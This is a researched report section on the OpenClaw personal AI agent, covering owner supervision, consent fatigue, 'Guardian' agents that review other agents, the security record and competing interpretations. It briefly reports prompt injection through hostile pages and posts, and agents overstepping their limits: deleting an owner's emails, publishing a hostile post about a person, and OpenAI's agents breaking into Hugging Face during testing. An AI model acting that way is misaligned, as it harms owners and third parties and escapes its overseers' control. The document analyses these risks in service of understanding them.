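| Result the author described | Posts | Author's concern was met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
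| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Supervision annoyed some people but not others. When a post was about approvals as such, the author's concern was met 67.7% of the time, above the average for all posts. Ma and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between a gate the owner sets in advance, a record the owner reads afterwards and a request that interrupts the work. One satisfied owner had a single gate, "nothing sends without a human". The complaints were mostly about requests. One owner's Mac mini kept requesting permission to do things the owner had just told it to do. Another owner ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared.

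Ma and colleagues also read 240 excerpts closely and found owners widening their agents' access. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. Others learned what their agents had been doing only after costs had built up. One of them had been paying for 48 heartbeats a day on one of Anthropic's more expensive models just to check whether anything was scheduled. Another owner, who clearly took security seriously, wrote that OpenClaw opens the gateway to every network by default, although the project's documentation and Censys both describe a local-only default.

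These examples show that such things happened but not how often. The researchers counted posts, so an owner who wrote fifty counts fifty times, and Reddit attracts enthusiasts. The study period also ends four months before version 2.0. The study doesn't measure how often owners approved or refused a request, and because approval prompts were off by default, many may never have been asked.

Even an owner who wants to check what an agent has done may find it hard. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent messages and expects the agent to read only a few of them. The agent may search several channels, look up stored preferences, consult a connected account and save new notes for later use. OpenClaw's controls help the owner configure all this, but they don't make it easy to see what the agent opened or how long it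 will keep the information.

More approval prompts would not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on OpenClaw, describe consent fatigue, in which people who repeatedly see the same kind of request begin to approve it by reflex. They give no figures for OpenClaw, but the complaints on Reddit fit the description. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) comes close to measuring this in an experiment. Students completed five tasks with OpenClaw and answered questions about trust, control and the guardrails they wanted. To protect them, the study used mock tuition statements and a test email account. People may be more relaxed with an invented document than with their own, so even a careful experiment of this kind can't establish what owners allow at home.

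In *Chancen der KI*, an autumn interview with the Austrian magazine trend, Steinberger estimated that about 50 agents were then working for him. He gives his private agents a great deal of freedom. He watches his work agents more closely, and each has a "Guardian" agent to which it must justify actions such as sending files. According to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, he says these checks often lead an agent to drop a plan or find a simpler one within the rules.

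A guardian is a reasonable response to consent fatigue because repeated requests don't make it less careful. But it is also a language model, and its decisions depend partly on text written by the first agent, which may have read a hostile web page. Of the two arrangements, his private one is looser and more like an ordinary owner's.

### The record of harm

OpenClaw's security record looks quite different when the cases are sorted by whether they show a flaw, an attack or a loss. Reports often treat the three as the same thing.

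| Evidence | Examples | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that researchers demonstrated | The stolen-token link, ClawJacked, write access to Moltbook's posts | An attack was possible |
| Attacks in the wild | Infostealers on ClawHub, probes of decoy machines | Somebody tried |
| Harm to a known person | Yue's emails, the post about Shambaugh, June Chong's photographs | Somebody suffered |

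Researchers have recorded hundreds of entries for the top row, and Ma and colleagues cite an analysis of 470 security advisories for OpenClaw alone. The bottom row has three cases, none of which is known to have involved a hacker. Two came from agents working for their owners, and the origin of the third is unknown.

The evidence of attacks is strongest for the malicious skills, because researchers could download them and identify the malware. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects data from decoy machines, recorded 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April that contained the name of OpenClaw, Clawdbot or another AI product or company, such as Claude or Hugging Face. That is one or two a day. Somebody was looking for AI tools, but the decoys held nothing to steal, and some of the requests may have been unrelated to OpenClaw.

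Claims of actual damage are harder to check. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), an incident entry from February, reports confirmed attacks that led to data breaches and takeovers "across multiple countries". The summary is AI-generated and doesn't name a victim or give an amount. In explaining why this counts as an incident, it mixes researchers' demonstrations with thefts by attackers. Claw Times describes a listing that a user called "fluffyduck" posted on the criminal forum BreachForums on 22 February. It presents the listing as a consequence of OpenClaw's lack of a central way to update or shut down instances. The listing is the seller's own claim, and the seller had reason to exaggerate.

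None of these sources documents a sum of money stolen from an owner through OpenClaw. That is weak evidence that no such thefts took place. An infostealer copies a login cookie in seconds, and the thief may use it weeks later on a different computer, so an owner who sees a strange payment has no reason to connect it with a skill installed the month before. Police and court files may list such cases as card fraud or account theft, with no mention of an agent.

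Small losses also leave few traces. If 1,000 owners each lost $200, the total would be $200,000, but each might settle it with a bank or write it off. Many countries require companies to report certain data breaches, but people usually don't have to report losing their own files. Incident databases depend heavily on press coverage, so they record an accident with a Meta director's inbox but not the same accident in an ordinary household.

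Other errors inflate the record. Security companies have a reason to exaggerate the dangers they describe because they sell protection against them, and one event can appear in several databases. Two of the OECD's entries on OpenClaw are mainly about companies banning it, so the number of entries doesn't show how many injuries occurred.

Only 1,026 of the 44,767 Reddit posts that described a result, or 2.3%, were mainly about exposure to risk, and that category includes harm the poster only expected. In the excerpts that Ma and colleagues read, owners worried about the access they had granted and did not describe damage. These users therefore probably seldom noticed harm in the first three months. Thefts that went unnoticed would not appear in the posts.

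### Competing interpretations

Gary Marcus, and Andrej Karpathy in his second post, treated OpenClaw as a danger to anyone who ran it. Simon Willison explained why people might run it anyway by comparing it with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. NASA had kept launching shuttles despite damage to their seals, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On this view, an agent that behaves well for a month is dangerous partly because its owner becomes less careful.

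The evidence on owners' behaviour supports him. Yue connected her real inbox after weeks of successful tests, and the Reddit users added phone numbers and bank cards. The comparison can survive the lack of a disaster, since NASA also had a good record until January 1986, but that makes the prediction hard to test. Most failures of personal agents also differ from a shuttle accident because they affect one household at a time. The comparison fits best where many agents depend on one source, such as a popular skill, an OpenClaw update or Moltbook's checklist. An attacker who controlled one of these could have reached thousands of agents within hours.

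Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "peak AI theater". That description fits the first weeks well. Marketers were behind several of the most alarming posts, and the talk of consciousness faded along with the audience. But it covers only what the agents wrote. Staged posts could still carry prompt injections, the agents reading them had access to real mailboxes, and the database held working-format keys to other services.

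Steinberger and Sam Altman saw OpenClaw as a useful product with faults that time would fix, and its survival supports their view. Auto-GPT had faded within months, while OpenClaw was still among OpenRouter's largest users ten months after the craze began. Large companies also copied the idea. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, one user's look back after a year, lists personal agents from Google, Perplexity, Meta and OpenAI, and others from Xiaomi and LG that run on OpenClaw. The user had broken his installation many times and still recommended having a personal agent, but he also called OpenClaw the first great warning about such agents.

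The fixes only partly support Steinberger and Altman. The open gateways were ordinary faults, and the project has largely dealt with them. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, and the project chose to allow by default the broad access that makes it dangerous. The Information reports that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's rival product, by default asks before editing files and runs in a virtual machine. Commercial developers could therefore keep much of the usefulness with safer defaults, although their users may also learn to click "approve" without reading.

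The evidence supports the warning's account of how people behave better than its forecast of how much damage would follow. Owners did give their agents access before it was safe. The recorded harm stayed small, but the record would miss much of any harm that occurred.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while the company was testing them. The documented OpenClaw cases were smaller, such as a few hundred deleted emails or a hostile blog post. Serious incidents may appear first in laboratories, because a laboratory can test its newest models before anyone else has them, while a hobbyist usually runs a few agents on released models. One case can't establish this, though, and a break-in at a company with a security team is much more likely to become known than a theft from a private owner. The case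 also weakens the hope that professional supervision would have solved the hobbyists' problem, since it happened during a test by one of the largest AI companies.
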